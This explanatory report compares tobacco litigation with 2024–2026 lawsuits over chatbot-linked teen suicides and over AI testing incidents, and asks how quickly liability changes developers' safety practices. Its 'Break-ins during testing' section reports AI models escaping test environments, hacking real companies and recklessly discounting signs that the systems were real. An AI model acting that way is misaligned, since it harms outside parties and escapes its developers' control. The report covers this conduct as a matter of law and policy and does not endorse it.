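Smokers began suing cigarette makers in 1954, soon after studies linked smoking to lung cancer, but the companies paid no damages for four decades. They denied that smoking had caused the plaintiffs' cancers, argued that smokers had chosen the risk, and made each case as expensive as possible. A lawyer for R.J. Reynolds boasted in 1988 that the company won by making its opponents spend all their money. That year a New Jersey jury awarded $400,000 to the husband of Rose Cipollone, a smoker who had died of lung cancer, but an appeals court overturned the award and the family dropped the case in 1992.

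The companies' position weakened in 1994. Leaked documents revealed that the chief lawyer of one manufacturer, Brown & Williamson, had privately called nicotine addictive in 1963. Mississippi also sued the industry to recover what the state had spent on treating sick smokers, and other states followed. The companies could not argue that a state had chosen to smoke, and a state could use statistics about its whole population instead of proving what had caused one person's cancer.

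In June 1997, the tobacco companies offered to accept regulation by the Food and Drug Administration and pay $368.5 billion if Congress barred class actions and punitive damages for their past conduct. A Senate bill then increased the payment and removed most of the protection. The companies campaigned against the bill, and it failed in June 1998. That November, they settled with 46 states for about $206 billion over 25 years and accepted limits on their advertising. The largest companies immediately raised their prices by 45 cents a pack, which passed much of the cost to smokers but probably also persuaded some to quit.

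The 1997 offer came three years after Mississippi sued, and it is the exchange that the theory predicts. Philip Morris later supported binding rules even without getting protection from lawsuits in return. It began to support FDA regulation around 2000 and backed the law that Congress passed in 2009, which does not affect product liability suits.

Liability was only one of Philip Morris's reasons for supporting the law. The company sold about half the cigarettes in the United States, and advertising limits would make it harder for competitors to catch up. Its main rivals opposed the law. Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone studied the company's internal documents and concluded in 2005 that it wanted regulation to repair its public image and improve its position in litigation.

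### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to AI characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google eight months later. Character.AI announced new protections for minors the same day.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it, according to Moen (2026) in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a summary of court records on an app maker's website. The company had argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred every claim, but Conway declined to rule at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech.

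Character.AI made its largest change five months after that ruling. On October 29, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 within four weeks (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*). The change was narrower than some headlines suggested. The Kentucky Attorney General noted in a complaint that minors could still use other features, including one for building stories with AI characters.

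In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle Garcia's lawsuit. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) called the agreement a landmark for cases about harm from AI. The case ended on October 15, almost two years after Garcia filed it, as part of a wider settlement with many families. The court record does not include the amount.

Three days earlier, Character.AI had filed for bankruptcy. The company partly blamed its legal costs, but Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that by the company's own account the business was unsustainable even without them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company spent $56.1 million on computing between January and August, or about $7 million a month, while its revenue had never exceeded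 $5.3 million a month.

Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), a company statement, reports winning bids of just over $32 million for the app and $20 million from Disney for a license and some other assets. A court will consider both sales on December 7 and 8. The company had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*, so a family with a new claim would have to compete with other creditors for the roughly $52 million from the sales. The judgment-proof problem can therefore arise in AI without a catastrophe, at least for a small company.

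### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI on August 26. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they argue that OpenAI already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. OpenAI published plans for stronger safeguards the same day the suit was filed and introduced parental controls about five weeks later.

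The court case has moved much more slowly. OpenAI answered in November that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and had not caused his death. According to the company's filing, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used ChatGPT. At the end of January 2026, a judge grouped the case with about a dozen others and paused them all until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026).

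By July there were about two dozen such cases, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, thought the litigation could last for years. As of late October, Moen had found no court ruling that held any chatbot company liable for a death or injury. On December 1, more than 15 months after the Raines sued, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported that the families were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

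These families sued within months because, unlike asbestos workers, they suffered an immediate loss and could often read the conversations on the victim's own device without waiting for a leaked memo. But they still have to prove causation, which is difficult because suicide usually has several causes, and plaintiffs in the tobacco cases faced a similar problem.

### Lawsuits, publicity or pending laws

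No court ordered any of these product changes, but their timing suggests that the lawsuits contributed. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) suspected from the timing of Character.AI's restrictions on minors that lawyers had influenced the decision. But there were other pressures too. Forty-four attorneys general had written to chatbot companies that August, California had enacted a law on companion chatbots two weeks before Character.AI's announcement, and two senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors the day before it.

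Three weeks before the Raines sued, OpenAI had added reminders to take breaks and said it was working on better ways to detect distress. The lawsuit probably sped up work that had already begun. The complaint quoted long passages from Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT, which generated much of the press coverage, so the effects of the suit and the coverage are hard to separate.

Meta offers a rough comparison because it was not a defendant in the chatbot suicide cases, although it faced many lawsuits over teenagers' use of its social networks. In late August 2025, about two weeks after Reuters published Meta's lax internal rules for chatbots, the company restricted what they could discuss with teenagers. Publicity and political pressure can evidently produce a quick change without a suit over the product itself.

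The size of the claims also suggests that damages were not the main concern. If OpenAI eventually paid $20 million in each of 50 cases, the total of $1 billion would be about 0.1% of its March 2026 valuation. OpenAI had more to fear from losing parents' trust or from a strict new law.

There is some evidence that OpenAI's position on regulation also changed. In January 2026, less than five months after the Raines sued, it joined Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, in proposing a California ballot measure on AI and children. However, Common Sense Media had already proposed its own measure, and OpenAI had responded with a rival one. The prospect of a contested vote on stricter rules explains the agreement at least as well as the lawsuits do.

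### Break-ins during testing

In the summer of 2026, AI models from several developers entered real companies' systems during tests. In July, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9. It explained in a September assessment that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google also confirmed break-ins by their models.

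None of the hacked companies appears to have sued. Their losses may have been small, and negligence law often does not cover purely financial harm. They may also prefer to stay on good terms with the developers.

On October 14, about three months after the OpenAI incident, eight state attorneys general sued the company. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. The states also raise the danger of AI agents committing computer crimes, and cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face incident. Iowa added a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

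This exposes OpenAI to some liability for a testing accident, but mostly under laws against misleading consumers. A company can reduce that exposure by testing more carefully or by promising less. The complaints cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to spend more computing power on safety research as evidence against the company, which gives other developers a reason not to make such pledges.

Federal lawmakers reacted slightly faster than the states. Senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability at the end of September, and Trahan's draft on third-party lawsuits followed a week later.

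### Lawsuits and model releases

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the month the Raines sued. By November 2026, it had released at least five more numbered versions, up to GPT-6.2, about one every three months. The table compares the lawsuits with that pace.

| Case | Harm to lawsuit | Lawsuit to payment | Exposure to safer practice | Exposure to changed position on regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
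| Asbestos | 33 years from Borel's first exposure | 4 years to Borel's win on appeal | Use more than halved within 7 years of that ruling | A few years to support for compensation bills |
| Tobacco | Often decades of smoking | 44 years from the first suits to the national settlement | 44 years to the advertising limits | 43 years to the 1997 offer, about 46 to Philip Morris's support for FDA rules |
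| Garcia | 8 months | Almost 2 years to the final settlement | Same day for small changes, 1 year for the limits on minors | No clear change |
| Raine | 4 months | No payment after 15 months | Same day for plans, 5 weeks for parental controls | Under 5 months, though a rival ballot measure explains it as well |
| Testing incidents | About 3 months, by states | None yet | Too early to tell | Too early to tell |

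If developers release a new model every three months, about eight generations came out during the Garcia case. A court ruling on which precautions a chatbot needed in 2024 may give developers little guidance about an agent that works alone for days. Even the earlier bargains over workers' compensation and vaccines, which took about ten years and four years, would be slow compared with the pace of model releases.

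Courts can act quickly when a plaintiff wants an order instead of money. In April 2026, a woman asked a California court to block her ex-boyfriend, who was allegedly stalking her, from using ChatGPT. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that about a week after she sued, the judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked. But she knew whom she feared and which account he used, and nobody could ask for a similar order against an unknown danger in a model still in development.

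Defenders of liability reply that a company can react before a judgment. A two-year delay makes little difference to the expected cost. At 7% interest, $1 billion due in two years is equivalent to about $873 million today, while $1 billion due in 33 years, the time between Borel's first exposure to asbestos and his lawsuit, is equivalent to about $107 million. The long delay before disease appeared therefore weakened the threat to asbestos makers far more than slow courts weaken the threat to AI developers.

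Investors, insurers and lawyers have all acted before courts ruled. Share prices rose within days of the Supreme Court argument in *Bestfoods*, months before the justices reduced parent companies' liability. Insurers began to exclude AI from business policies before any court had held a chatbot company liable for a death. OpenAI and Character.AI announced safeguards on the day families sued them.

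Investors and insurers react early to lawsuits only if they expect a real loss. Tobacco investors knew for 40 years that lawsuits might ruin the industry, but the companies kept winning, so the threat did little to change how they behaved. AI developers have not yet lost a case over a death. If they win the first trials, investors and insurers may stop worrying about later ones.

These groups also differ in how fast they can influence a release. Insurers usually change their terms at annual renewal, and OpenAI has recently released about four models a year. Investors can sell their shares in seconds but know little about an unreleased model. A company's own lawyers can advise on every release, so liability can affect safety decisions fastest through them.

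Lawyers' advice may not make the model safer. The state suits use OpenAI's own admissions against it, which gives lawyers a new reason to recommend the silence that Ramakrishnan warns about. The 1935 asbestos letter shows how long silence can keep others from reacting. Plaintiffs, insurers and investors cannot respond to an accident they don't know about, so laws that require developers to report serious incidents, as California's now does, may speed up liability's effects more than faster trials would.
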